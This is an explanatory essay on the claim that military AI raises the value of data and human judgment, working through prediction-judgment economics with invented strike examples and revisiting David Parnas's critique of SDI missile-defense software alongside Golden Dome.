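# Prediction and Judgment in War: Whether AI Makes Data and Human Judgment Matter More

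## The claim and the terms it uses

Military artificial intelligence (AI) includes armed drones that can attack a target without a pilot's command, software that searches surveillance images, and programs that manage supplies. China and the United States both invest heavily in it. Much of the excitement and fear comes from the expectation that machines will take over the work of soldiers. Avi Goldfarb, an economist at the University of Toronto, and Jon Lindsay, who teaches cybersecurity and international affairs at Georgia Tech, think this expectation is mostly wrong.

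Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) argue in *Prediction and Judgment* that machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs find patterns in large sets of examples, has made prediction much easier. This raises the value of the things that go with prediction, namely good data and clear human judgment about what is worth doing. Both may be scarce in war, so they conclude that an army that relies more on AI will depend more on its people. Several words in this argument have technical meanings that differ from their everyday ones, and the argument depends heavily on the difference.

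### Four parts of a decision

"Prediction" here means using available data to fill in missing information. That information may be about the future, such as tomorrow's weather, or the present, such as what a blurred shape in a photograph is. Translating a text and planning a route also count. In *Artificial Intelligence in War*, an earlier paper for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020) held that nearly every impressive AI achievement up to then was a triumph of prediction in this sense.

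The paper divides a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. Its main example, from Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb's *Prediction Machines* (2018), is the choice of whether to carry an umbrella. Records of past weather are the data, and a forecast that rain is likely is the prediction. The judgment is how much you mind getting wet compared with how much you dislike carrying an umbrella. The action is taking the umbrella or leaving it at home. Two people with the same forecast can make opposite choices without either being mistaken. A better forecast would help them both, but each would still have to judge how much getting wet matters.

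Goldfarb and Lindsay match their terms to the "OODA loop" (observe, orient, decide, act), a standard description of how a fighting force takes in a situation and responds to it. They pair data with observe, prediction with orient, judgment with decide, and action with act. The match is rough, and they concede that in a real organization the phases run in parallel, with complicated feedback between them, and that the words carry different connotations in different professions. A commentary on command and control from CSIS, another Washington think tank, warns that the line between the machine that predicts and the person who judges will blur as commanders come to depend on the machine.

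Goldfarb and Lindsay still use the loop to describe the history of military automation. Industrial machinery automated much of the "act" step by moving soldiers and delivering fire from a distance. Digital sensors and networks then automated much of "observe". Each change put strain on the other steps. For example, precision weapons let smaller forces do the work of mass bombardment, but somebody had to know exactly where to aim, which made command and control more complex. AI is now automating part of "orient", and Goldfarb and Lindsay expect the strain to move to "decide".

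### Bread, butter and the price of prediction

That expectation rests on the economic distinction between substitutes and complements. When bread gets cheaper, people buy more of it and want something to put on it, so demand for butter, a complement of bread, rises. Crackers are more of a substitute, so shoppers may stop buying them when bread gets cheaper.

*The Simple Economics of Machine Intelligence* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb 2016) uses photography as its historical case. When computer chips made arithmetic cheap, engineers turned photography from a chemistry problem into an arithmetic problem. Film chemicals lost value and digital camera components gained it. On this view, cheap prediction similarly lowers the value of human prediction skills and raises the value of judgment, because more predictions are made and someone has to decide what each result is worth. The article's example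 is medicine, where cheap diagnosis finds more conditions early and leaves doctors and patients with more treatments to choose between.

More predictions do not always require more human judgment, however. A single judgment can sometimes serve a million predictions, if people can say precisely in advance what to do in each kind of case and let the machine apply the rule. Goldfarb and Lindsay accept that this prespecified judgment leads to automation, and they add that it tends to pull authority towards the top of an organization, where a commander sets the rule and machines carry it out. Where cases vary too much for a rule, decisions spread downwards instead. For example, a developer could write the treatment into the software when a diagnosis points to one clear treatment, but not for diabetes or depression, where treatment depends on the patient. Whether AI raises the demand for human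 judgment therefore depends on how many situations are similar enough for one judgment to cover them, a question that the formal economic model treats in detail.

### Two senses of "judgment"

The economics literature uses "judgment" narrowly. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, acknowledge that the term has a broad meaning but use it for "a very specific skill": working out the payoff of each action in each state of the world. In their example, a bank must approve or refuse a credit-card payment. If it knows whether the payment is honest, it approves or refuses accordingly. If it is unsure, it also needs to know how bad it would be to refuse an honest customer and how bad it would be to approve a fraudulent payment. Judgment is the work of finding those values, which takes time and effort. The model assumes that only people can do it, because AI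 currently has no way to work out values that reside with humans.

Soldiers usually use "judgment" in a wider sense, to mean understanding a situation, weighing it and deciding well. An essay in War on the Rocks, an online defense magazine, describes command decisions this way, as interpreting mixed information while balancing political and military factors. Pfaff (2026), in *Fighting with Data*, a publication on AI in US Army command, also uses the wide sense, since the central problem there is when commanders should trust a conclusion that a machine helped produce.

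Suppose an officer sees vehicles gathering near a river and concludes that the enemy means to cross. Colleagues would call that good judgment, but in the economists' terms it is prediction, because the officer has inferred a missing fact, the enemy's intention, from the available data. Judgment in the narrow sense is deciding whether stopping the crossing is worth the loss of a battalion. The economic argument gives no reason to expect the officer's skill at inferring the enemy's intention to become more valuable. If anything, it implies that the skill will lose value wherever the data are good enough for a machine to learn it.

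Goldfarb and Lindsay use "judgment" in both senses. In the 2020 paper they call the setting of goals and limits, such as rules of engagement, the consummate act of judgment, which is the narrow sense. They also expect front-line troops to assess whether the data behind a prediction are reliable and to reprogram systems when something unforeseen comes up. The need for this skilled human work may well grow, but the theory about payoffs does not establish that it will. That would take evidence of how armies behave.

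The boundary between prediction and judgment may also shift. Agrawal and Goldfarb acknowledged in 2016 that it "isn't clear cut" and that people would recast some judgment tasks as a series of predictions. Their example of a self-driving car already does this by learning to predict what a human driver would do. A reader commented under the article that a machine able to predict the human consensus on an ethical question could adopt that consensus, which would make prediction a substitute for judgment. In a 2022 interview for a Georgia Tech news release about the journal article, Lindsay asked when judgment itself would be automated, or whether parts of it never could be.

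### From a business book to a theory of war

The argument began as advice to managers, in a 2016 article on the *Harvard Business Review* website. The book *Prediction Machines* followed in April 2018, with a chapter on the value of judgment. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Prediction Machines*, written for a military readership, presented its argument as a way to make sense of conflicting claims about AI. The 2019 chapter with the credit-card example supplied the mathematics.

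Lindsay's 2020 book on information technology and military power explained why the tools that armies buy to reduce uncertainty become new sources of it, as staff struggle to connect systems and negotiate access to data. The Brookings paper of November 2020 combined this work with the business argument and added an enemy who wants your decisions to go wrong, which matters less in business. Its subtitle describes human judgment as both an organizational strength and a strategic liability. The *International Security* article kept that structure and added data as a second complement to prediction and a second target for attack.

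The claim concerns machine learning that performs particular prediction tasks. The 2020 paper sets aside machines that match the human mind, and Lindsay's *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) still classed such machines as science fiction. The theory may therefore not hold if more general systems can do more than predict. It still has support from Brenner's *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise* (2026), which concluded that AI will improve planning and short-term political forecasting but that people cannot rely on it for judgment.

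### Which tasks suit machines

If AI needs data and judgment, its usefulness for a task should vary with how much of each is available. Goldfarb and Lindsay presented this idea in 2020 as a table with four boxes.

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Defined judgment** | Automation advantage (logistics and administration) | Automation risk (targeting error) |
| **Difficult judgment** | Human-machine teaming (intelligence and planning) | Human advantage (strategy and command) |

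Logistics and administration suit machines because peacetime bureaucracy has already given these tasks stable goals and orderly records. The Georgia Tech release offers a civilian parallel in the mining company Rio Tinto, whose self-driving trucks run on well-mapped routes and need people mainly when something blocks the road. But *Artificial Intelligence And the Human Context of War*, a shorter version of the argument in The National Interest, says that efficient resupply could not have made up for Russia's failure to plan for determined resistance in Ukraine.

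Targeting error is the worrying case. The weapon has a clear goal, such as destroying enemy vehicles, but the data it uses to identify them is thin or unreliable, so it fires on civilians or its own side. Part of the danger is that a clear goal makes full automation look reasonable.

Intelligence and planning have the opposite problem. Sensors produce more material than analysts can read, and software can help sort it, but the material is hard to interpret and can lose its relevance when the mission changes, which someone has to notice. Here AI works as a decision-support system, which offers an assessment while a person formally makes the decision. Strategy and command remain with people because they combine poor information with disputed aims, which Goldfarb and Lindsay think is the most likely combination in military operations.

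The table is useful, but it doesn't define how much data is plentiful or how hard a judgment must be to count as difficult. A defender of the theory could therefore explain any failed system after the fact by saying that the data must have been sparse. A fair test has to assign the task to a box before looking at how the machine performed. A task can also change boxes, because an enemy who changes tactics can quickly make plentiful data useless.

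### Two predictions and the rival view

The abstract of the 2022 article draws two strategic implications, that military organizations that adopt AI will tend to become more complex and that data and judgment will become attractive targets. The economics blog Marginal Revolution reprints the abstract in full in *Why Artificial Intelligence Increases the Importance of Humans in War* (2022).

The 2020 paper explains the prediction about complexity. Faster or more precise action in one part of a force requires more coordination from the rest, and it brings together units, agencies and allies with different priorities. Earlier investment in surveillance and reconnaissance already produced larger headquarters and better-educated personnel, and AI should have the same effect. Junior soldiers will have more responsibility. Goldfarb and Lindsay borrow General Charles Krulak's phrase "strategic corporal",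 meaning a low-ranking soldier whose choices have political consequences, and add that the corporal will now also need to be a talented hacker. They warn that giving more people a say in each decision can lead to second-guessing and paralysis, or to offices trading favors. The prediction would be wrong if armies that adopted AI widely ended up with smaller staffs and simpler chains of command, or with less need for skilled people.

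Goldfarb and Lindsay predict that adversaries will target data and judgment because a clever enemy will change a problem that a machine has become good at solving. The enemy can poison the data the machine learns from, or adopt tactics that the training examples do not contain. They also expect attacks on judgment through disinformation, attempts to split alliances, and the deliberate presentation of targets that are morally hard to strike. They admit that adversaries have always attacked political will, so such attacks alone are little evidence for the prediction. A shift of effort towards data and judgment when the other side comes to rely on AI would support it.

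They infer from these two predictions that wars with AI may be longer and less decisive. This is the most speculative part of their argument. In 2020 they accepted that war could become faster and more volatile, and said only that AI-enabled conflict had "the potential" to drag on. By 2022 they thought uncertainty and friction were likely to replace "rapid robotic wars".

That last phrase describes the view they oppose, which Georgia Tech called the "substitution theory" of AI. On this view, autonomous systems replace soldiers, making armies less dependent on human labor and lowering the domestic cost of fighting. They also sense, respond and swarm faster than people can, which gives the side that strikes first an advantage and makes deterrence less stable. King (2024), in *Digital Targeting*, noted that belief in a coming military revolution was widespread and that much of the scholarship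 had focused on drone swarms.

The claim that AI will replace people in war is separate from the claim that it will make war faster. In *Algorithmic Speed and the Future of Lethality*, Watson (2026) argues that AI shortens decision time and shifts the advantage from the individual weapon to the process that finds and ranks targets, though institutional judgment still has a place at critical points. A force could well hire more analysts and lawyers and also strike more targets in a day than before. Evidence that AI shortens the time from detection to strike would therefore count against the forecast of slow wars, but it wouldn't show whether the faster force needs fewer people.

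## The economic model behind the claim

Agrawal and colleagues circulated a formal version of the economic argument as a working paper in January 2018 and published it as a book chapter in 2019. It describes one person making one decision, with examples from banks and hospitals. In standard decision theory, the decision-maker knows how good each outcome would be but not which one will occur. In this model, the decision-maker must also spend time finding out how good each outcome would be.

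### A choice between holding fire and striking

The decision-maker chooses between two actions. The safe action always yields a payoff of S. The risky action yields either R or r, where R > S > r. The world is in one of two states, with probabilities μ and 1 − μ, and in each state the risky action has probability v of yielding R. Prediction reveals which state the world is in, while judgment reveals whether the risky action would yield R or r in a given state.

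Suppose a commander sees a line of trucks at night and can strike or hold fire. The two possible states are that the trucks are bringing ammunition forward or that they are carrying troops away. Striking is not clearly the right choice in either state. Destroying the ammunition might stop an attack, or it might wreck ceasefire talks. Hitting the retreating troops might weaken the enemy for months, or it might bring a neighboring country into the war.

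Let holding fire pay 0, a good strike 10 and a bad strike −30, with v and μ both at 0.5. These numbers are invented for illustration and come from no real battle. They give four cases:

- **Neither prediction nor judgment.** A strike is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−30) = −10 on average, so the commander holds fire and gets 0.
- **Prediction alone.** A perfect machine tells the commander that the trucks carry ammunition. The commander still doesn't know whether destroying it would be good or bad, so a strike is still worth −10 and the result is still 0.
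- **Judgment alone.** The commander works out, at no cost, whether a strike would be right in each state. One time in four it is right in both, and the commander strikes and gets 10. If it is right in only one state, the commander cannot tell which state this is, so a strike is worth −10 and the commander holds fire. The average is 2.5.
- **Both.** The commander knows what the trucks carry and whether a strike is right in that case. Half the time it is, which gives an average of 5.

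Prediction adds nothing without judgment and 2.5 with it. Judgment adds 2.5 without prediction and 5 with it. They are complements because each raises the value of the other.

Now suppose that earlier reports make it 90 percent likely that the trucks carry ammunition, so μ is 0.9. If a strike would be right against ammunition and wrong against troops, striking without further information is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−30) = 6, so the commander strikes. Judgment alone is now worth 4, because the commander gains 10 in a quarter of cases and 6 in another quarter. Judgment and prediction together are still worth 5, so the machine adds only 1.

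| | μ = 0.5 | μ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Prediction alone | 0 | 0 |
| Judgment alone | 2.5 | 4 |
| Both | 5 | 5 |

The same reasoning works for any payoffs. With free judgment and no prediction, the decision-maker gets R when the risky action is right in both states, which has probability v², and S when it is right in neither, which has probability (1−v)². The risky action can also be right in only the first state or only the second, each with probability v(1−v). The decision-maker then gets the larger of S and the risky action's average payoff across the two states. That average is μR + (1−μ)r if the risky action is right only in the first state, and μr + (1−μ)R if it is right only in the second. Agrawal and colleagues point out that judgment alone can move someone from the safe action to the risky one, as it does when μ is 0.9. They exclude such cases from their main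 analysis because they want to study decisions where prediction matters. Their central result therefore applies where the situation is too uncertain to act on without more information.

### Judgment that takes time

Unlike in the example, judgment takes effort or time in the model. In each round of thinking, the decision-maker has a probability λ of working out the payoff in one state. Each failed round delays the decision and multiplies its eventual payoff by a discount factor δ, which is below 1. On average, the decision-maker keeps a share λ / (1 − (1−λ)δ) of the payoff. If λ is 0.5 and δ is 0.9, that share is about 91 percent.

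A payoff of zero cannot shrink, so the truck example needs new numbers with the same gaps between them. Holding fire now has a payoff of 30, a good strike 40 and a bad strike 0, with v and μ again at 0.5 and δ at 0.9. Without a machine, the commander either holds fire at once or thinks about one state and goes on to the other only if a strike looks right in the first. With a machine, the commander needs to think about only one state.

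| Chance of working out a payoff in one round | Best result without prediction | Best result with prediction | Prediction adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30.0 | 30.0 | 0 |
| 50% | 30.0 | 31.8 | 1.8 |
| 65% | 30.0 | 33.2 | 3.2 |
| 75% | 30.9 | 33.9 | 3.0 |
| 100% | 32.5 | 35.0 | 2.5 |

When judgment is very hard, the commander holds fire with or without the machine, so prediction is worth nothing. As judgment gets easier, prediction gains value until the commander would think through both states even without a machine. After that, the machine only saves the commander from thinking about the state that isn't happening, which is worth less to someone who thinks quickly. In this range, better judgment lowers the value of prediction, so the two are substitutes.

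The formal result contains both limits, but the abstract of the model mentions only the first, that prediction and judgment are complements "as long as judgment is not too difficult". This doesn't contradict the earlier example, because the example compared having judgment with having none, while the formal result compares slightly better judgment with slightly worse.

The first limit is awkward for the military argument. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect human judgment to remain important in war partly because it is notoriously difficult there. In the model, difficulty beyond a certain point makes judgment less important. If a crew has seconds to decide and no time to weigh the consequences, a better prediction does not make its judgment more valuable, because the crew simply takes the default action.

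### One rule or many decisions

The basic model also assumes that knowledge of a payoff expires once the decision is made, so each act of judgment can inform only one decision. Prespecified judgment removes that restriction. Suppose working out whether a strike is right takes 6 units of staff effort and gains 5 units of benefit. This isn't worth doing for one convoy. For a hundred convoys that are alike in every way that matters, one act of judgment still takes 6 units but gains 500.

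Agrawal and colleagues allow for many possible states in their model. Suppose a force may meet 100 kinds of situation, and its machines can identify 60 of them. For 40 of these 60, someone already knows the right action and has programmed it. People judge the other 20 when they come up. In the 40 situations that the machines cannot identify, the force follows a default. If better prediction raises the number of identifiable situations from 60 to 80, people have 40 kinds to judge. But if programmers also write rules for another 30 of the 80, people have only 10. Better prediction therefore increases the demand for human judgment only if the number of identifiable situations grows by more than the number covered by rules.

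Rules may well spread, because the more people exercise judgment, the more chances others have to study it and turn it into software. Agrawal and colleagues raise this possibility but call it speculation. They also doubt the common view that the most complex tasks will stay with people. When nobody can tell which situation they are in, the best available choice may be a fixed default, which a machine can follow.

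This fits badly with the table of military tasks, which assigns strategy and command to people because data are sparse and judgment is difficult. In the model, people keep the middle cases, where a machine can identify what is happening but nobody has settled in advance what to do about it. In the table, those cases fall under intelligence and planning. Goldfarb and Lindsay may still be right about command, but they need a separate reason, such as the lack of any acceptable default.

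Rules shift authority to higher command because someone has to write them in advance, and because the force gains most if the same rule applies everywhere. The engineers who put the rule into code also gain influence. Local officers lose discretion, and a mistake in the rule repeats in every case the rule covers. Armies have used thresholds of this kind, notably for target lists in Gaza.

When cases differ too much for a rule, junior officers make more of the decisions, because a headquarters cannot decide every case and junior officers usually know the details. Most military orders combine rules and case-by-case judgment. An order to fire only on vehicles that have already fired is close to a rule, while an order to avoid excessive harm leaves someone to decide in each case what is excessive.

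Spreading decisions also makes them harder to supervise. Agrawal and colleagues compare a contract to a computer program, since both have to specify in advance what should happen. When a decision requires judgment, an employer cannot write down the right action beforehand and has to rely more on subjective assessments of performance. Similarly, an army could check whether an officer followed a rule, but it would have to review a judgment call with hindsight.

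### The kind of judgment that gains value

*Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018) presents a companion model in which better prediction raises the value of some judgment and lowers the value of the rest. In this model, the decision-maker roughly knows the payoffs, but the risky action may carry a hidden opportunity or a hidden cost that they can find only through judgment.

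In the first set of numbers, a strike is worth 10 in the good state and −30 in the bad one, with even odds. A hidden opportunity would add 24 to the value in the good state, and a hidden cost would subtract 24 from it. Without a prediction, the commander plans to hold fire because a strike is worth −10 on average. Finding a hidden cost doesn't change that plan. Finding an opportunity raises the average to 2, so the commander strikes.

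When the state is predicted to be good, the commander plans to strike. Finding an opportunity does not change that plan, but finding a hidden cost turns a gain of 10 into a loss of 14, so the commander holds back. Better prediction replaces the judgment that finds reasons to act and makes the judgment that finds reasons not to act more valuable. For someone equally good at both, better prediction makes judgment more valuable overall only if the possible loss is more than twice the possible gain. In this example the loss is 30 and the gain is 10.

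If that carries over to war, staff who ask what a strike would damage, such as lawyers and regional specialists, would become more important, and staff who look for new openings would become less important. This assumes that holding fire is the default. In the chapter's medical example, the safe action is an invasive examination, and a better reading of the scan lets doctors do fewer of them. Similarly, a crew whose default is to shoot would hold back more often if its predictions improved.

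The companion model also covers people who have too many decisions to monitor closely. The more kinds of case a person monitors, the worse that person judges each one. The person does best to concentrate on the cases where judgment matters most and accept the machine's answer in the rest, including some where the person would have done better. The person keeps formal authority over all the cases, but the machine has "real authority" over those that nobody examines. This is the best use of limited attention, unlike automation bias, in which people trust the machine too much. When cases that need judgment become more common, the person should watch fewer kinds of case more closely and leave more kinds to the machine.

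The two models give different answers about which kind of machine a person with good judgment should prefer. In the chapter, Agrawal and colleagues conclude that better judgment makes accurate predictions more valuable than frequent ones. In the companion model, they find that people who are better at spotting hidden costs should, under some conditions, prefer more frequent but less reliable predictions, because they can catch some of the bad ones. These results depend heavily on how a model describes the person using the machine. In *Training AI for When Humans Will Use It*, Bryan and Gans (2026) reach the related conclusion that training an AI only for accuracy is generally not best when people will check its output and combine it with other information.

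### What the model assumes about people

The model assumes that only humans can judge, as Agrawal and colleagues say in a footnote. The mathematics does not depend on who does the judging. If a machine could find out whether a strike was right, prediction and judgment together would still be worth 5, and prediction would still be worth nothing without judgment. The model therefore supports the claim that judgment matters, but the further claim that people matter depends on the assumption that only they can judge.

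In the companion paper, judgment covers whatever people cannot describe well enough to program. This makes the theory hard to test. If a machine learns to do something that used to require judgment, a defender of the theory can reply that the task was prediction all along. The claim that machines cannot judge would then be true by definition, and no one could use it to work out how many people an army needs.

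Agrawal and colleagues explain that when a person overrules a machine, the machine gains an example of human judgment, and with enough examples it can predict when a person would intervene. They see three obstacles: some events are too rare to provide enough examples, people may refuse to share data, and workers may sabotage the training of their own replacements. Rare events seem the most serious obstacle in war, since no army has thousands of examples of a decision to invade, but a long air campaign may produce thousands of recorded approvals and refusals of routine strikes.

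Agrawal still held in 2025 that only people can weigh values and trade-offs, according to the published summary of *The Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (Euchner and Agrawal, 2025). But *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) found that knowing which action to take in a given state does not always complement stronger cognitive tools.

Even if people still make the judgments, they may not be the same people who make them now. Agrawal and colleagues give the example of radiologists, whose profession the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 had no future. A machine might estimate that a mass in the liver has a 66.6 percent chance of being benign. Someone must still decide whether a biopsy is worth its risks, but that could be another doctor later in the patient's care. A US Air Force officer, writing in The Strategy Bridge, expected military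 planners and subject specialists to make such judgments as "reward function engineers" who set the machines' objectives.

### Where war departs from the model

Much of what officers call judgment counts as prediction in the model, so a machine can substitute for it. Suppose an experienced officer can tell with 90 percent confidence what the trucks are carrying. Without a machine, this raises the value of the decision from 2.5 to 4, so the officer's experience is worth 1.5. With a machine that identifies the cargo perfectly, the decision is worth 5 whether or not the officer has that experience, so the experience no longer adds any value.

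Georgia Tech's material on the journal article quotes a call for "human sense-making" as well as moral and ethical decisions. Sense-making ordinarily means working out what is going on, which is mostly the skill that the machine replaces in this example. Poor data may still make sense-making hard to automate, but that difficulty does not follow from the economics of complements.

The model also needs a safe action with a known payoff, and holding fire is often not safe. With the first set of payoffs, suppose that holding fire is worth −20 if the trucks are bringing ammunition for an attack that night, and 0 if they are carrying troops away. At even odds, holding fire and striking blind are both worth −10. Prediction alone improves the result to −5, since the commander can strike the ammunition and leave the troops alone. Judgment alone also improves it to −5, and the two together bring it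 to 0. Each adds 5 whether or not the other is present, so they are neither complements nor substitutes. One example doesn't overturn the theory, but it shows that the conclusion depends on having a safe default, which a force under attack may lack.

The model assumes that people judge correctly once they have thought long enough. If a commander instead misjudges one strike in ten, in either direction, the payoff with a perfect prediction is 3 rather than 5. If the commander misjudges one in four, the gain disappears, and always holding fire would do as well. Better predictions can't correct these misjudgments, and a force that strikes more often because its predictions improved will also act on more of them.

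The model has one decision-maker and no opponent. Agrawal and colleagues leave it to future work to add other people whose actions affect the outcome. In war, a coalition may have no single set of payoffs to discover, because its members disagree about what a good result is. An enemy may disguise ammunition trucks as troop transports, or put civilians on board to make a strike harder to justify. The formulas also have no separate term for data, which are included in how often the machine can make a prediction. Goldfarb and Lindsay's expectation that enemies will attack data and judgment is reasonable, but it comes from strategic reasoning, and the model neither supports nor contradicts it.

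### More valuable and binding

A complement can become more valuable without becoming the binding constraint. Suppose a force identifies 15 targets a day, its officers can properly assess 40, and it has missiles for 10. Missiles limit it to 10 strikes a day. If AI raises the number of identified targets to 200, that limit stays the same, and hiring more officers would not increase the number of strikes. It might improve the choice of targets, depending on how much the targets differ. If the force also gets missiles for 100 targets a day, officers become the limit at 40.

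Even then, an army doesn't have to recruit more officers. It can write rules that cover most of the targets, let officers spend less time on each, or give the machine real authority over the cases that seem least important. In a market, a rise in the value of something usually pushes up its price and draws in more supply. Careful assessment has no such price in an army, so the army may not notice that it has become more valuable until a bad strike reveals the shortage.

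To get from the economics to a claim about military power, Goldfarb and Lindsay therefore add the premise that good data and clear judgment may be missing in war or less available than in business. Where the premise holds, more prediction will not help much, but it can hold for some armies and tasks and not others. If judgment is the binding constraint, identified targets should pile up awaiting a decision, and adding reviewers should raise the number or quality of strikes. If data are the constraint, reviewers should have time to spare while the machine produces few usable predictions. If targets move straight through with little review, the force has bypassed the constraint, and the question becomes how much worse its decisions are as a result.

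## Missile-defense software and the conditions automation needs

Some military decisions leave no time for review, so people have to make every judgment in advance and build it into the machine. Defense against nuclear missiles is the best-known early example. In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan asked American scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete", and the Pentagon set up the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called Star Wars, to work out how. Computers would have to detect an attack, predict where the missiles would land, tell warheads from decoys, assign targets to weapons, guide the weapons and check whether each shot had worked. In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, Lindsay uses SDI to argue that the main limits on military automation lie outside the machine.

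### Why David Parnas resigned

David Parnas, a computer scientist at the University of Victoria in Canada, had helped develop the battle computer program for the US Navy's A-7 aircraft. In 1985 he joined a panel of nine scientists who were paid $1,000 a day to advise the SDI office on computing, according to the New York Times report *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible* (Mohr, 1985). He resigned on 28 June. He did not object to weapons development in general, but he thought nobody could build software for this system that anyone would trust. *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985) gives his reasons in eight short essays.

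Parnas began by noting that software for aiming a weapon depends on assumptions about how the target flies, how often to measure its position and which signals to ignore as noise. SDI's designers could not be certain these assumptions would hold for Soviet warheads and decoys, and the Soviet Union could make some of them wrong on the day of battle. An attacker could also destroy part of the network, so the designers couldn't know which sensors and computers would still be working. Parnas had seen software cope with broken parts only where engineers could predict the failures from experience, failures were rare and independent, the system had spare capacity, and a missed deadline did no lasting harm. A nuclear attack would meet none of these conditions.

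Engineers also could not test the system realistically before it was needed. This matters more for software than for a bridge. A small change in the load on a bridge produces a small change in the strain, so engineers can test a few loads and calculate the rest. In a program, one unusual combination of inputs can set off a sequence of steps that nobody has examined. Even small changes to military aircraft software therefore require ground and flight tests, and some errors still show up only in battle.

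Programmers normally correct those errors in the field. Parnas described how the Navy flew programmers to its ships by helicopter, and how trucks carrying computers in Vietnam had debugging notes on their walls. He expected a missile-defense war to last 30 to 90 minutes, which would leave no time for repairs.

Parnas also rejected mathematical proof as a way to make up for the lack of testing. A proof can show that a program matches its specification, the written statement of what it should do. The proofs he had seen were for programs of well under 500 lines, while SDI would need the largest software project ever attempted. Even a proof for the whole system would have had little value, because nobody knew enough about the attack to write a reliable specification.

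Parnas did not expect AI to help. The AI programs he criticized copied rules of thumb from human experts, and he doubted that any expert could reliably tell a warhead from a decoy in flight. Modern machine learning needs examples rather than an expert's rules. The best available examples of an enemy's decoys may be recordings of the enemy's own tests, and the enemy chooses what to show in those. Much of his objection therefore still applies, although the technology he criticized is obsolete.

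### Replies to Parnas, and a new shield

Commander James Offutt of the SDI office told Mohr that current programming techniques were "probably" not reliable enough, but that SDI existed to find better ones. He was convinced that computer simulation could provide realistic tests. Simulation can expose errors in code, but its builders have to make assumptions about Soviet decoys, and if those are wrong, the software can pass every simulated test and still fail in an attack.

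A harsher reply is in the computer files of John McCarthy, a founder of AI research. The draft *Statement on SDI* (1985) argued that no principle of computer science prevents people from writing 10 million or 100 million correct lines of code. It cited AT&T's telephone switching program, which had close to 50 million lines, and accused SDI's critics of exaggerating the relevance of their expertise to help a political cause. The point about principle is fair, and Parnas did count sheer size among the difficulties. But a telephone network carries real calls every day, so its engineers can correct it as they learn, and SDI would have had no such period of ordinary use.

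Parnas did not expect 20 years of research to change his conclusion, and Lindsay thinks he could have named a much longer period. Wordyard (2007), a blog, judged that Parnas had been right, while noting that the likely threat had shrunk from the Soviet arsenal to a handful of North Korean missiles. The record is weaker evidence for his conclusion than it looks, though, because SDI remained a research program. Nobody saw its software fail in an attack, and cost, physics and the end of the Cold War could each explain why the United States never built the full shield.

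The United States is now trying again with Golden Dome, a planned shield against ballistic, hypersonic and cruise missiles. Lisa Porter, a former senior Pentagon official, argues that the system must make decisions without human input because attacks will move too fast (Sherman, 2025, *Golden Dome requires fully autonomous battle management, former DOD official says*). The first large tests focused on software and the links between sensors and weapons (DefenseScoop, 2026, *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software*).

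Developers make up for the shortage of wartime data with simulation, as Offutt did. Lockheed Martin has demonstrated a system for defending Guam that uses results from thousands of simulations to recommend which weapon to fire. ExecutiveBiz's *Lockheed Demos AI Battle Manager for Guam Defense* reports the company's claim that the prototype met all the criteria of an Army evaluation against a simulated attack. This is useful evidence that the parts work together, but weak evidence of how the system would perform against an enemy who behaves differently from the simulated one.

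A smaller attack would be easier to prepare for. *Missile Defense Reimagined*, an article on Golden Dome's strategic effects, concludes that the shield may offer limited protection against rogue states. A country with few missiles can probably surprise the defender less, and the defender can keep weapons in reserve to shoot again after a miss. Parnas was criticizing a much more ambitious goal, a defense reliable enough to make nuclear weapons obsolete.

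The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) is better evidence for Goldfarb and Lindsay's claim that AI makes data more important than for their claim that it makes human judgment more important. It was easy to decide that an incoming nuclear warhead should be destroyed but hard to recognize one, so more officers weighing the consequences would not have helped. Parnas worried about the absence of programmers who repair systems in use. Their skill is not judgment in the narrow sense, but Lindsay still counts such repair work as a complement to automation.

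### Why business AI may not transfer to war

Lindsay generalizes from Parnas by arguing that AI has done so well in business because of institutions, the shared rules that let people cooperate. Good data depend on common standards, access agreements and regular maintenance, and clear judgment depends on organizations that can collect opinions and settle disputes. A ride-hailing company can automate routes and billing because it has standardized maps and records of many past trips, but it still relies on the driver to keep passengers safe in crowded streets.

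War undermines both the reliable data and the settled goals that automation needs. Enemies hide, lie and attack the sources of information. Lindsay also draws on the theory of why wars happen. Fighting is costly, so two governments that agreed about their relative strength and about what each would accept should prefer a deal. If war breaks out anyway, at least one of them has probably misread the situation, which suggests that wars happen where prediction is poor. Goals are also unsettled, because military services disagree about doctrine, political parties about war aims, and the public about which targets are legitimate. Lindsay concludes that the conditions that favor AI conflict with those that favor war.

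The argument about the outbreak of war applies only to some kinds of prediction. A government can misjudge how long its enemy will fight while its software correctly recognizes the enemy's tanks. Armies are also institutions, with common maps, reporting formats and standard procedures, and they can collect data in peacetime. Lindsay accepts these points, which is why he expects automation to succeed in some military work.

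### Eight conditions for machine learning

To define more precisely which work suits machines, Lindsay uses eight conditions that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell listed for civilian jobs in a 2017 *Science* article. Lindsay thinks all eight are complicated in war, though one is easier to meet than the rest. The last column is an assessment of what AI systems of 2025 and 2026 have changed.

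| Condition | Lindsay's view of war | Change by 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Well-defined inputs and outputs | Rarely met, because hundreds of factors interact | Little for whole campaigns; narrow tasks such as labeling images could already meet it |
| Large sets of digital examples | Exercises supply some, but every war is different | Partly loosened, since general models need fewer new examples |
| Clear goals and feedback | Goals are vague, disputed and changing | Little |
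| No long reasoning that needs background knowledge or common sense | Most command decisions need both | Much loosened |
| No need for a detailed explanation | Commanders must justify their decisions | Partly loosened |
| Tolerance of error | Often met, with important exceptions | Little |
| A problem that doesn't change quickly | Both sides keep adapting | Little, though general models may adapt faster |
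| No need for dexterity or mobility | Fighting and repair are physical work | Loosened for flight, less for repair |

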